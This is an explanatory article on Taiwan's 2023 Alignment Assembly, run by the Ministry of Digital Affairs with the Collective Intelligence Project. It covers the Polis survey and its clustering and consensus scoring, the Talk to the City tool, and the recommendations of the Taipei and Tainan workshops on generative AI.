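# The 2023 Alignment Assembly of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the Collective Intelligence Project

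## What the assembly asked and who ran it

The 2023 Alignment Assembly in Taiwan was a public consultation on how the state and the Ideathon, a government ideas competition, should respond to generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request). The Ministry of Digital Affairs, or moda, began with an online survey in July, then held day-long workshops in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. According to the ministry's official report on the results, *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, 403 people had voted in the survey by 1 August and 95 took part in the workshops.

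The term "alignment assembly" comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang led in 2023. Siddarth had worked in Microsoft's Office of the Chief Technology Officer, and Huang had been a research engineer at Google DeepMind. CIP uses the term for a process in which members of the public deliberate on a question about AI and the result goes to a body that can act on it. In Taiwan that body was moda, under its minister, Audrey Tang.

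### Alignment, deliberation and sortition

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system behave as people want it to. The definition doesn't specify which people, and people want different things. At the workshops, Tang argued that a single company often trains the most advanced models and supplies them to the whole world. Because cultures and values differ between regions, Tang said, a model from one source tends to favour particular groups (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*). The ministry therefore aimed to align AI with what Taiwan's public wanted.

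*We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), starts from the usual division of labour, in which technologists build, investors choose what to build, regulators steer away from harm, and everyone assumes the public will benefit. CIP thought this would fail for AI because the effects are so large and arrive so fast. It argued that the market incentives of a few firms cannot supply a public view of what AI is for, and that legislation is slow and rather blunt. Its founding document, the *CIP Whitepaper*, described a three-way trade-off between progress, safety and participation. "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress, "authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety, and "shared stagnation" keeps participation but gives up progress. CIP bet that research into better ways of making decisions together could ease the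 trade-off.

Siddarth and Huang partly agreed with the objection that most people do not know enough about AI to help. At an OpenAI event described in Andresen's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023), Siddarth said that you cannot just ask people what tests they would design for AI models. Huang added that experts know what is feasible to test, while the public has specific worries that ought to count. In an interview with Scott, *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, Huang also pointed out that a few researchers in a room do not know everything other people are doing with AI. This is a good argument for asking the public about harms and priorities, but a much weaker one for asking them to draft rules. The Taiwanese assembly went on to ask for some of both.

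Deliberation distinguishes the process from an opinion poll. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) contrasted it with elections, which add up votes and let the winner take all, so citizens in a minority may never get a proper hearing. In deliberative democracy, citizens discuss a matter, listen to one another and form a collective opinion that can influence the decision. This takes time and skilled facilitators, and few people can stay for the whole of it. According to moda's report, such events usually have 20 to 50 people.

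With numbers that small, the results depend heavily on who takes part. Sortition is the choice of participants by lottery, so that the group resembles the population. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript *Conversation with OpenAI*, Tang said organisers can draw a hundred times as many names as they need and replace anyone who declines with someone in a statistically similar situation. Tang also called the method expensive. Taiwan reserved it for its most controversial topics, such as what to do with the Chiang Kai-shek Memorial Hall, where a decision needs something like the legitimacy of a referendum.

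Most of the workshop participants were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, and the rest were experts and scholars whom moda had invited. The 2023 assembly did not select participants by lottery. The results are evidence of what an interested and fairly specialised group thought, and may not reflect the views of Taiwan's wider public.

### CIP's five pilots of 2023

CIP did not consider a lottery essential. Huang told Scott that citizens' assemblies are very useful but take too long and cost too much for the many smaller decisions that AI companies make. Huang's simpler method was to pick a decision to influence, check that public input could improve it, choose an audience, a question and a tool, and get the decision-maker to commit to using the result.

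In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project tried versions of the alignment assembly with quite different partners. Its *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots, and Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* gives more detail on the two with AI companies.

| Pilot | Participants | What CIP wanted to know | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit for Democracy | People from the White House's summit | What policymakers think generative AI will do to democracy | A survey of opinion, with no particular user named |
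| OpenAI | About 1,000 Americans, a representative sample | Which risks and harms of language models to measure and reduce | OpenAI's model tests and release criteria; standards and regulation |
| Taiwan (moda) | Online voters; Ideathon volunteers and invited experts | How the Ideathon and government policy should respond to generative AI | The Ideathon and Taiwanese policy |
| Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans, a representative sample screened for some knowledge of AI | Which principles of behaviour AI should follow | An experimental Anthropic model trained on the principles |
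| Creative Commons | Not stated in CIP's list | How the foundation should respond to AI training on works under its licences | The foundation's own position |

OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in CIP's wider programme, and each had its own pilot, which consulted only Americans. Because moda's announcements name both companies as partners in the Alignment Assemblies, a reader could wrongly conclude that they had put Taiwanese opinion into their models.

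Taiwan's assembly is the only one of the five for which CIP named a government ministry as partner. It also avoided two weaknesses that Democracy Technologies saw in the company pilots: they took place entirely online and looked only at the United States. The company pilots were more independent, however, because CIP took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic and kept editorial control. In Taiwan the ministry, which had real powers to act on the advice, commissioned the workshops, supplied the survey platform and was the main recipient of the results.

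### The question, the promise and the Ideathon

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worded the core question for Taiwan as "How should the Ideathon, and Taiwan's governmental policy more broadly, respond to generative AI?" It had in mind copyright, due compensation, bias and discrimination, fair use, public service and wider effects on society. CIP promised that the results would "directly structure the Ideathon" and that policy would incorporate them "over the next year".

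The question combines a decision about the Ideathon with a much larger one about national AI policy. moda organised the Ideathon and could change its rules, but national AI policy involved much more of the government. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, was already drafting a basic law on artificial intelligence. CIP made a firm promise with a date attached, although it did not control the decision. moda was more careful. When it announced the partnership, it expected only that the project could give "important information" to policymakers and technology developers (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023). In its later report on the results, it warned that no deliberative event can guarantee an effect on policy.

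The Ideathon is open to anyone with an idea about life in 2040, the year around which moda expected 6G mobile networks to mature. *Ideathon*, an introduction to the first edition by PDIS, a digital-innovation team in the Taiwanese government, contrasts the event with the Presidential Hackathon, where citizens expressed wishes and digital experts built the solutions. In that first edition, individuals submitted "future news", an imagined event or report from 2040 in any medium, and teams submitted design concepts.

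The theme of the competition's second edition, in 2023, was diversity and inclusion. In its poster *2023 IDEATHON* (2023), the Ministry of Digital Affairs hoped that human imagination and AI would inspire each other. The competition's stated purpose was to influence policy and industry. The ministry's slides on gender equality in the competition, *策略司性別平等推動作為*, list 2,013 entries, about 24 per cent of them from students and about 18 per cent from people in the arts and cultural industries.

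Generative AI created an immediate problem for the Ideathon, because anyone could now produce a polished picture of 2040 in minutes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) had to decide whether to accept such entries, whether to judge them separately and what entrants should disclose. One purpose of the workshops was to revise the submission rules for the next Ideathon, and moda defended its choice of participants by saying that people who enter the competition are the right people to ask about its rules. That reasoning doesn't cover the half of the core question about government policy, and moda conceded in the same report that future organisers should think harder about representativeness there.

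Tang also wanted the competition to prepare people for the survey. In the ministry's transcript of the talk with OpenAI, Tang described a plan to invite people to the survey only after they had submitted a vision of 2040. Tang expected most of them to use generative AI for the entry, but thought that even this small effort would put them in a frame of mind to write better statements.

### vTaiwan as the model

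CIP described the pilot as an adaptation of vTaiwan, a consultation process from g0v, Taiwan's community of civic-minded programmers. vTaiwan's best-known case dates from 2015, when the ride-hailing company Uber came into conflict with Taiwan's taxi drivers. The organisers looked for points of agreement between the two sides using Polis, an online survey tool in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Three ministries with different views of Uber each chose an opening statement, and the organisers drew others from the public positions of Uber, the taxi union and the drivers' cooperatives. Tang told OpenAI that vTaiwan had led to half a dozen laws and regulations, including one on Uber.

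The 2023 assembly kept vTaiwan's basic sequence of using an online survey to find the issues and then holding meetings to work on them. The Uber dispute that vTaiwan handled had identifiable parties and something definite to regulate, whereas generative AI affected schools, artists, civil servants and newsrooms in different ways, and no single group could speak for "the other side". Such a question is likely to produce broader and vaguer conclusions, however well the method had worked before.

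vTaiwan also ran a project on AI of its own in 2023, with a grant from OpenAI. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, reported on it that November, and it is separate from moda's assembly.

### Who did what

moda's Department of Digital Strategy commissioned the Center for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability at National Chengchi University to hold the workshops. The centre had worked on contentious questions of technology before, such as where to store nuclear waste. National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in 'Democratizing AI Futures' Social Dialogue* (2023) divides the work more finely. A sister body, the Centre for Innovative Democracy, helped moda set up the discussion framework and settled the six workshop topics from research and the survey results. The commissioned centre staged an opening performance, wrote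 the scenarios, facilitated the tables and took the notes. Owen Lu, an assistant professor at the university's International College of Innovation, and the student Tiffany Hsu helped to build an image-generating exhibit and used AI to summarise the notes.

Two other groups handled the survey technology. The PDIS team at the National Institute of Cyber Security, which Tang chaired, maintained polis.tw, the Taiwanese installation of Polis, according to Tang's September 2023 speech *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*. The AI Objectives Institute used its tool Talk to the City to turn the open survey data into a visual, interactive report.

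CIP's role is less clear. The Ministry of Digital Affairs and National Chengchi University both describe who did what, but neither names a task that CIP, Siddarth or Huang carried out in Taiwan. The month before the launch, Huang told Scott that CIP had been "working with" Tang on the assembly. *Democratizing AI*, an insider's account, also describes the pilot as a collaboration with CIP but gives no details. CIP probably supplied the name, the core question and the link to an international programme. It is unknown whether Siddarth or Huang also helped with the survey statements, the workshop design or the recommendations.

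Part of the explanation may be that Tang belonged to both organisations. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) listed Tang as a member of its alignment assemblies team, with Siddarth and Huang as co-leads. In *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örke* (2023), Tang also claimed to have helped with the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments and, when asked whether this was ministry work, replied, "this is my 20% project". If CIP's ideas reached the Taiwanese process mainly through Tang, a list of contractors would show little of CIP's influence.

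### From partnership to published results

Tang was in California around the Summit for Democracy in late March 2023 and held a public conversation there with CIP, as Tang recalls in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*. The Taiwanese assembly then ran as follows:

- **25 May 2023:** moda announces that it has become an official partner of CIP.
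- **July:** the "Democratizing AI Futures" dialogue opens through the Ideathon, with the survey on polis.tw.
- **1 August:** the organisers take stock of the votes in order to design the workshops.
- **26 August and 2 September:** the workshops take place in Taipei and Tainan.
- **29 December:** the university team completes the Chinese text of the results, with the English translation in progress.
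- **26 January 2024:** the date on which moda plans to publish.

The last two dates come from a working draft of the web page, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊* (2024). The report appeared on the ministry's website, though perhaps not on the planned day. The schedule had also slipped slightly earlier in the project. Tang had told OpenAI to expect the survey in June and the meetings in July.

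moda held a second and larger assembly in March 2024, on information integrity, meaning roughly whether people can rely on what they read and see online. That one did aim to mirror the population, and in *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024) a member of the minister's office called it "statistically representative of the entire Taiwan", a description that does not fit the assembly of 2023.

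## How opinions were gathered and sorted with Polis

### Who could take part

It is unclear whether moda followed Tang's plan to invite only Ideathon entrants to the survey. Yen-Lin Huang (not CIP's Saffron Huang) described the survey in *Democratizing AI* as a way to collect views "from Ideathon attendees", which is consistent with the plan. But in its English report, moda called the voters "netizens" with an interest in discussing AI and mentioned no entry requirement. The word "netizens" is weak evidence that anyone could join, because moda's Chinese draft text refers only to members of the public who had ideas about AI and were willing to discuss them.

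Some survey statements are about the competition itself, such as whether AI works should have a separate award and whether an entrant may finish an AI image in Photoshop, so Ideathon entrants very probably took part. Other people may have too, because neither account shows that access to polis.tw was restricted.

In the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, Tang argued for this restriction in reply to Arka Dhar of OpenAI, who had tried Polis and noticed that colleagues wrote better statements than outsiders the company paid. Tang thought the decision to restrict participation should depend on the purpose. If taxi drivers are about to block the streets, the government wants all of them on the platform, however poor their statements, because the survey gives them another outlet for their sense of injustice. If the government wants usable policy ideas, a small hurdle such as the Ideathon entry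 makes sense.

The entry requirement also affected who answered the survey. Most entrants to the competition about 2040 were likely to use generative AI, so the requirement favoured people who were comfortable with it. The survey therefore probably overstates how positively Taiwan's public felt about AI.

Tang's main argument for sortition was that a random sample of 1,000 people tends to reach the same conclusions as one of 10,000, and the main drawback was the expense. Tang preferred a design in which anyone could help set the agenda online and a group chosen by lottery would then work out a consensus. In 2023 moda ran the online stage but held no lottery afterwards.

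Self-selection does fairly little harm to a list of issues, because one person is enough to raise an issue, but it makes percentages much less reliable, since they describe only the people who happened to vote. A lottery would not have removed every bias. Tang pointed out that Taiwan has 20 national languages but cannot reliably run a deliberation in all of them, so in practice everyone has to think in Mandarin.

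### From votes to a map of opinion

A Polis survey starts with seed statements, which the organisers write so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Three of the nine seeds in the Uber consultation were about the voter, such as "I have taken an Uber". Moda's report on the AI survey did not separate the seeds from the statements that participants wrote, although the two can draw different levels of agreement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis surveys and found that 70 per cent of the organisers' opening seeds had majority agreement, compared with 84 per cent of participants' own statements.

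Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to statements, which makes it hard to take the discussion off topic, but they can submit their own for others to vote on. Moderators can approve or remove these submissions.

The order of the statements is only partly random. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, the developers' account of the method, that the software shows a statement more often if it is new, if it helps to tell voters apart or if people tend to agree with it. Gelauff calculated that after ten votes, a statement everyone accepted has 121 times the weight of one everyone rejected, other things being equal. Standard Polis was meant to work this way in 2023. The modified copy that polis.tw ran on probably did too, so popular statements had a better chance of collecting votes.

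By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements. Polis arranges the votes in a matrix with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The average voter had answered about 21 statements, so most cells were empty. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because these people would otherwise clump together in the middle of the map.

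The seven-vote rule probably explains why Polis put only 260 of the 403 voters into groups. If so, the other 143 cast at most 858 votes in total, and the grouped voters cast about 30 each on average. That covers about a quarter of the statements, and Polis filled in their missing votes with averages.

Polis reduces each voter's row of 126 numbers to a point on a flat map, which is easier to picture. It uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the rows differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. For example, if people who find AI in government trustworthy also tend to think that fear of technology is exaggerated, agreeing with either statement will move a voter the same way along one axis. Polis then moves people who answered few statements outwards,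 to compensate for the averages that fill the gaps in their rows. Someone who voted on 30 of the 126 statements ends up about twice as far from the centre as they would without this adjustment.

A two-dimensional map leaves out much of the variation in the votes. In the Uber consultation, according to Small and colleagues, the two axes captured 22 and 6 per cent of that variation, so the map left out more than 70 per cent. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) also objects that principal component analysis is not designed for agree-or-disagree data.

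Polis next groups voters whose positions are close together. K-means clustering assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. To keep the display stable as votes arrive, it changes the number only after a new one has come out best four times in a row.

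Polis sorted participants in the AI survey into three groups based on their votes; participants did not choose their own group. From its reading of the votes, moda described group A as people who cared more about human interaction and expected AI to change part of the present situation, group B as fairly neutral, and group C as optimistic about AI tools.

The number of groups, three, is also less certain than it looks. Polis always looks for at least two groups, even if opinions form a single cluster. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes of 112 surveys, the number of groups matched the published one in only 70. Polis builds each new grouping on the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes came in. Treating groups A, B and C as three camps in Taiwanese society would therefore be a mistake.

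### Group-informed consensus

The groups matter because Polis uses them to find statements that appeal across divisions. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square*, place the method in a family they call bridging-based ranking, along with Birdwatch, Twitter's system for crowd-sourced notes on posts. For each statement, Polis calculates one number per group and multiplies them together:

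score = the product, over all groups, of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme result. A group with no votes gets one half, and a group with a single vote in favour gets two-thirds. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score.

Here is an invented example with three groups in which everyone votes on two statements, X and Y.

| Group | Agree with X | Group's number for X | Agree with Y | Group's number for Y |
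|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 98 | 99/102 = 0.97 | 80 | 81/102 = 0.79 |
| 50 people | 45 | 46/52 = 0.88 | 40 | 41/52 = 0.79 |
| 10 people | 2 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 8 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| **All 160** | **145 (91%)** | **Score: 0.21** | **128 (80%)** | **Score: 0.47** |

X would easily win an ordinary poll, but Y scores more than twice as high as X on group-informed consensus. This is because most people in every group accept Y, while eight of the ten people in the smallest group reject X.

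The scores are useful for ranking statements within one survey, but comparing them between surveys makes little sense because they depend on the number of groups. If 80 per cent of every group agree, the score is about 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. The doubt about the right number of groups therefore makes the scores uncertain too.

Tang made a stronger claim to OpenAI, saying that Polis is "essentially clone proof". If 10,000 people joined and all voted identically, Tang said, they would share a single point on the map and could not make a minority group disappear.

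This is about half right, because a bloc of identical voters in the largest group can barely raise the score of a statement that a minority is reluctant to support, but can sharply lower the score of one that most other people like. Suppose 1,000 such voters join the largest group in the example and the groups otherwise stay the same. If they all agree with X, overall support rises from 91 to 99 per cent, but the score only rises from 0.21 to 0.22, because the largest group's number was already close to 1. If they all disagree with Y, the largest group's number drops from 0.79 to 0.07 and the score drops from 0.47 to 0.04.

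The groups might also change. In the method that Small and colleagues describe, every participant has a separate row. Participants who vote identically share a point on the map, but each still affects the averages that fill the gaps and the direction of the axes. Because Polis forms at most five groups, a large enough bloc could plausibly lead it to merge two smaller groups. Organisers still need to control who votes, and the Ideathon hurdle would have given some protection if moda enforced it.

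### What the voters agreed and disagreed about

The Ministry of Digital Affairs published overall percentages for the statements with the most agreement. These are the main ones, slightly shortened:

| Statement | Agree | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should carry appropriate labels for its sources | 95% | 145 |
| AI is at an early stage and could be an opportunity or a threat, so prepare for it without limiting yourself | 95% | 185 |
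| Use AI with a positive attitude and learn to use it well | 94% | 169 |
| Questions of intellectual property and legal liability need in-depth discussion | 94% | 155 |
| Public servants should have training before they use AI in their duties | 92% | 166 |
| The final judgment on AI matters belongs to humans | 92% | 152 |
| Standards for AI must take account of different cultures, not just one country's views | 88% | 171 |

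High agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from other people drew more agreement than disagreement. Dhar raised this problem with Tang, saying that everyone will accept that the sky is blue and that division appears only once a statement has details. Tang accepted that broad statements are hard to act on but thought they were useful early on, because they show people that agreement is possible. Tang's remedy was to run a survey for three or four weeks, so that people have time to come back with more specific versions, and to write seed statements with some nuance.

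By that standard, labelling sources and training officials are the most useful results in the table, because a ministry could act on either. But the word "appropriate" doesn't specify what a label should contain or who should check it. The statement about intellectual property calls for a discussion but doesn't specify who owns an AI picture. The statement about different cultures is closest to moda's reason for joining the project, but it also supports the aim without specifying any value that an AI model should follow.

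The published percentages combine all voters, so nobody can calculate the group-informed scores from them. This matters less for the highest figures. If 95 per cent of 145 voters agreed with the statement about labelling, only about seven did not. They could make up half of a group only if no more than 14 of its members voted on the statement, so the statement almost certainly had majority support in any group of reasonable size.

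moda also listed ten statements on which opinions diverged. Seven of them follow, with the figures and meaning of the Chinese text in the Ministry of Digital Affairs draft:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |
| AI will take the world from a "post-truth" to a "no-truth" era | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| AI damages original data and makes accurate data harder to obtain | 45% | 27% | 156 |
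| Relying too much on AI may harm students' social skills | 53% | 25% | 189 |
| Fear of new technology is exaggerated, and people can use it without understanding it | 55% | 34% | 185 |
| Things that humans make are more meaningful than things that AI makes | 60% | 20% | 163 |
| AI works should have a separate award | 66% | 15% | 48 |

Only the statements about government and the "no-truth era" split the voters almost evenly. On the separate award, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. moda saw no significant conflict between the groups and summed up the majority view as positive towards generative AI, with controls in certain areas.

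Some of these percentages are based on few votes. Only 48 people voted on whether government use of AI is trustworthy, with about 17 on each side, so a gap of one percentage point is less than one person. The "no-truth" result is based on 183 votes and is better evidence of a real split. moda reported 100 per cent agreement with a statement about AI as a tool that makes work more efficient, but from only 27 votes. Its tables are also inconsistent in places. The statement that people cannot rely solely on AI for security and judgment appears once with 92 per cent of 157 votes and once with 89 per cent of 77, without an explanation.

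Voters overwhelmingly wanted training for officials, and 87 per cent agreed that AI could lighten civil servants' workload if the government dealt with the risk of leaks. Far fewer called the government's use of AI trustworthy. Voters seem to have wanted officials to use AI under conditions that they did not yet believe were in place, but there were few votes on trust, so this reading is tentative.

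Anyone who relies on the English report will get some of this wrong:

- **Trust in government AI:** the English table has 5 per cent disagreeing where the Chinese has 35. A tie becomes an approval of seven to one.
- **Human and AI creations:** in English, the statement is that something becomes more meaningful when AI makes it. The Chinese is the reverse, so the 60 per cent were siding with human work.
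- **Number of statements:** the English wording suggests that each voter proposed 126 arguments on average. All the participants together produced 126.

Tang had advised OpenAI to promise in advance that it would respond to a set number of statements, such as the ten with the highest group-informed consensus, and warned that a survey looks like a show if its organizers don't respond to the results. moda described no such promise in its report. It used the survey mainly to find subjects for the workshops, and paid particular attention to the disagreements because votes alone could not explain them. moda also considered news coverage and international trends when it chose the six topics. This is probably why one topic was how to supervise AI, since none of the ten divisive statements is directly about regulation.

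### Talk to the City

Polis groups voters without processing the language of the statements, so it would form the same groups if the statements were pictures. The AI Objectives Institute's Talk to the City did process the language, using a large language model to sort the statements by theme. Readers could browse the themes in Chinese or English and question a chatbot that represented a cluster of opinions.

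nishio's *Hatsu Searches Polis 2.0*, a rough machine translation of an article from August 2023, includes an example that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a cluster on the ethics of AI, the user disagreed with a statement against using AI tools in evaluation. The chatbot replied that such tools can introduce bias or error, and that complex, subjective evaluations need human judgment. This gives a reader the reasons behind a position, which a percentage cannot do.

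However, the reasons the chatbot gave may not be the voters' own. People had voted only on short statements, and the model generated the rest of the argument, perhaps from its general training. Tang was open about this with OpenAI, calling a cluster "a virtual persona of sorts". The chatbot's replies are best treated as a guide to the statements, not as further evidence of what the participants thought.

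Tang's reason for using language models was scale. In a talk that Thian reported in *'Turning conflicts into co-creation'*, Tang argued that the human brain cannot process 1,000 different positions. But the 2023 survey had only 126 short statements, which an official could read in well under an hour, so the tool's main benefit was probably to make the results easier for outsiders to explore, especially those who could not read Chinese.

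## What the workshops in Taipei and Tainan did and recommended

### From disputed statements to six tables

The university team built the workshops around the disagreements in the survey. Each city had six tables, each with one theme and two or three questions. The Ministry of Digital Affairs did not publish which statement led to which theme, so the pairs below match statements to themes by subject. The questions are shortened.

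| Theme | Disputed survey statement on the subject | One of the table's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own use of AI | Government use of AI is trustworthy | If senior civil servants train an AI that then trains new recruits, how will the civil service develop? |
| Regulation | None | How strongly can the government supervise AI when most of the specialists work in industry? |
| Information identification | AI will bring a "no-truth" era; AI makes accurate data harder to obtain | If AI products had to carry information about their sources, would the public recognise AI content more easily? |
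| Open data | None directly | If people distrust AI because they cannot see how it processes data, what will its long-term effect on society be? |
| Intellectual property | Copyright costs will be less constrained as good derivative works get cheaper | If AI helps at an early stage of a work, can it count as a copyright owner? |
| Education and cognition | Relying too much on AI may harm students' social skills | What does reliance on instant answers do to students' thinking in the long run? |

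The themes overlapped. For example, tracing information to its source was relevant to both information identification and open data. No table was assigned the disputed statements about the Ideathon's rules, but competitions were on every table's agenda later in the day.

### Who sat at the tables

Of the 95 people who came over the two days, 61.1 per cent were men. About 40 per cent were between 18 and 29, and over 87 per cent were under 50. Schools and government think tanks accounted for 41.9 per cent of participants, civil society groups and companies for 40.9 per cent, and government bodies for 17.2 per cent. Over 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design, and the rest came from fields such as law, business, medicine and education. The age and employer percentages do not match whole numbers of people out of 95, so a few participants probably left those questions blank.

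The ministry attributed the large number of designers and technologists to the fact that most participants had come through the Ideathon. Tang later described the recruitment as inviting "the people who raise very good points" in the online survey. Both accounts could be partly true, because Ideathon entrants may also have written survey statements, and the plan for each table included members of the polis.tw community. But moda's report doesn't mention selecting people by the quality of their statements.

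The organisers placed the invited experts at tables with topics close to their own fields, but assigned the Ideathon volunteers at random because the volunteers' backgrounds were so varied. Random assignment makes it hard for people with the same interest to fill a table, but an illustrator with strong views on copyright could spend the day discussing the civil service.

The plan was for ten people at each table: six from the relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. Without the facilitators, there were 96 places over the two days. If the official total of 95 also excludes facilitators, the workshops were almost full and about eight people discussed each theme in each city. When moda reports that "most groups" in a city held a view, it presumably means at least four tables of this size.

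### How the day went

Members of the university team opened each workshop with a short play, so that participants would start from situations they could imagine themselves in. In the first story, an office worker sees an advertisement for an image competition that closes in less than ten hours, and uses generative AI to finish an entry in under six. A reviewer notices the use of AI, finds that parts of the image come from other people's work without credit, and asks the organiser to disqualify the entry.

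The second story takes place in a school. A student uses AI to write software that makes a photo of the teacher look like the actress Lin Chi-ling, and shares it with the class. A bored classmate uses it to make a picture of the student crying. The student's parent sees the picture, suspects bullying and complains to the dean, who is writing official documents with AI at the time.

Participants could also try the technology. According to National Chengchi University, an exhibit called "Face Off" turned a selfie into a picture of the person in a future scene. It ran on an isolated network, as the cabinet's new guidelines on generative AI required.

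The first round of discussion was about the effects of AI. Participants put their positive and negative views of AI on a shared sheet, which showed where people at their table would and would not use it. The facilitators then led them through the effects at four levels: the individual, groups with a stake in the issue, society as a whole and national government. At the end of the morning, each table presented its findings to the others.

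The second round was about policy. Facilitators first asked why people would still want a future with AI despite the problems they had just listed. Participants at each table then sorted their ideas into things the government should do and things citizens could do, and into three kinds of policy tool: laws and rules, strategies and programmes, and competitions. They ranked the ideas and combined them into plans of action. Facilitators wrote keywords on large sheets of paper as people talked, and summarised each table's suggestions at the end.

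The facilitators had rehearsed all this beforehand, partly to make sure the design met the expectations of the ministry unit in charge. They also had to bring in the viewpoint of public administration. This made it more likely that the ministry could use the results, but it also gave the ministry, as the client, some influence over what counted as a useful answer.

The organisers merged the tables' suggestions into one list per city, each with the same three parts: effects on society, measures for government and citizens, and ways to use AI in future joint projects. moda did not record which table proposed which item, how many tables supported it or whether participants approved the final text. The lists are therefore the organisers' summary, and participants might have objected to some of the wording.

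### Information identification, from survey to recommendation

Information identification means being able to tell whether information is accurate and whether AI made it. In the survey, voters overwhelmingly wanted AI-generated content to be labelled with its sources, but they were divided over whether AI would lead to a "no-truth" era. The organisers therefore asked how the widespread use of AI-generated data would affect society if nobody can inspect how the AI works, and whether compulsory information about sources would help the public.

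Participants in both cities recommended some form of tracing, unsurprisingly, since the second question had already suggested it as a possible answer. They also gave views on how to do it and who should be responsible. In Taipei, most tables thought that tracing was necessary and that the information should be clear, while a few thought it was completely unnecessary. Participants there wanted the government to advise companies and users on how to set up tracing, what the options were and what harm it might do. They also encouraged companies to form their own AI review committees or organise something like a fact-checking team.

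Participants in Tainan went further and recommended a compulsory identification code on finished works, along with a mark showing that AI had made them. One option was to disclose the "seed", the number from which an image generator starts its random process. Anyone with the same model, settings and instructions can usually reproduce an image from its seed, so disclosing it makes a claim about the image's origin easier to check. The government could check these claims, or volunteers could build a network to do so.

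Participants in Tainan also saw the main weakness of this idea. A category for AI works is meaningless if nobody can detect AI, because a dishonest entrant will leave off the mark. They proposed to "use AI to identify AI", but moda's summary does not cover how accurate such a detector would need to be or what would happen to someone wrongly accused.

The survey result gives less support to Tainan's proposal than it seems to. In the Chinese text of the Ministry of Digital Affairs draft, the popular statement is about labelling the data sources that AI content refers to, while Tainan's mark would show that AI made the work. A picture can be clearly marked "made with AI" without crediting the artists whose work it resembles. The people who agreed with the statement had therefore not voted for compulsory AI marks, although many might have liked the idea.

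### What the two cities recommended

The main recommendations were as follows. "Companies" replaces the word "manufacturers" in the official English, which is a misleading translation.

| Subject | Taipei | Tainan |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Who benefits from the labour that AI saves; false information; limits on human thinking and creativity | The skill of judging whether data are accurate; upgrading industry; turning AI regulation into a working system |
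| Tracing and marking | Government guidance on how to trace sources | Compulsory codes and marks on AI-made works |
| Oversight | Regular public hearings and workshops; company feedback platforms and review committees | Closer government supervision; companies supply databases for official records |
| Competitions | No separate AI category, but entrants disclose how they used AI | Decide what the competition is testing, then set categories by the use of AI |
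| Education | Use AI to spread education without widening gaps in access and knowledge | Courses in AI and information literacy |

The greatest practical difference was in oversight. The Taipei recommendations relied mostly on consultation, advice and companies checking themselves. The Tainan recommendations gave the state a larger role, but participants there wanted a system of rules that would let people use AI in every field and help industry upgrade. moda described the idea that companies should hand over databases as rather unusual, and did not explain what the databases would contain.

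The majority in Taipei thought competition entrants need only disclose their production records, their process or the proportion of AI in the work. A few tables still wanted a separate category and raised the question of standards for detection technology. In the survey, by contrast, most of the few people who voted on the matter wanted a separate award for AI works. The workshop may have changed some minds, perhaps by showing people how hard it is to separate AI works from others, or different people may have taken part. A separate award also differs slightly from a separate category, since one competition can give several awards to entries it judges together.

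Participants in Tainan began with the purpose of the competition. They said that how AI use matters depends on whether the competition tests technical skill, human qualities or the balance between human and machine. Entries could then be grouped into those with AI, without AI or with a certain proportion of it. Some participants suggested a group for what the official English calls "singing". The Chinese word means something like chanting a spell, and most likely refers to writing prompts for an AI image generator. This would have given the Ideathon a category for skilled use of AI, alongside one for the models themselves.

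Participants in both cities wanted more education, more cooperation between government and the private sector, and protection for human values as AI spreads. In its combined summary, moda reported that participants expected AI to strengthen the information technology industry, and expected people in design, translation and graphics to need help adapting. Participants also wanted clear regulatory boundaries and thought the people affected should have a say in setting them.

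Participants at most tables in Taipei accepted AI as a judge or, preferably, a coach, as long as humans kept a share in decisions. This was fairly permissive, given that many participants might one day have their own entries judged by AI.

### Whether the cities produced different "constitutions"

Tang later discussed these differences in an interview with the doctoral researcher Richard Haddock (Haddock and Tang 2025), saying that the two assemblies "produced different constitutions (model specs) city by city". In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles that developers use to train a model. In a separate talk, Tang said that people in Taipei and Tainan had "very different expectations" about the role of AI in the community.

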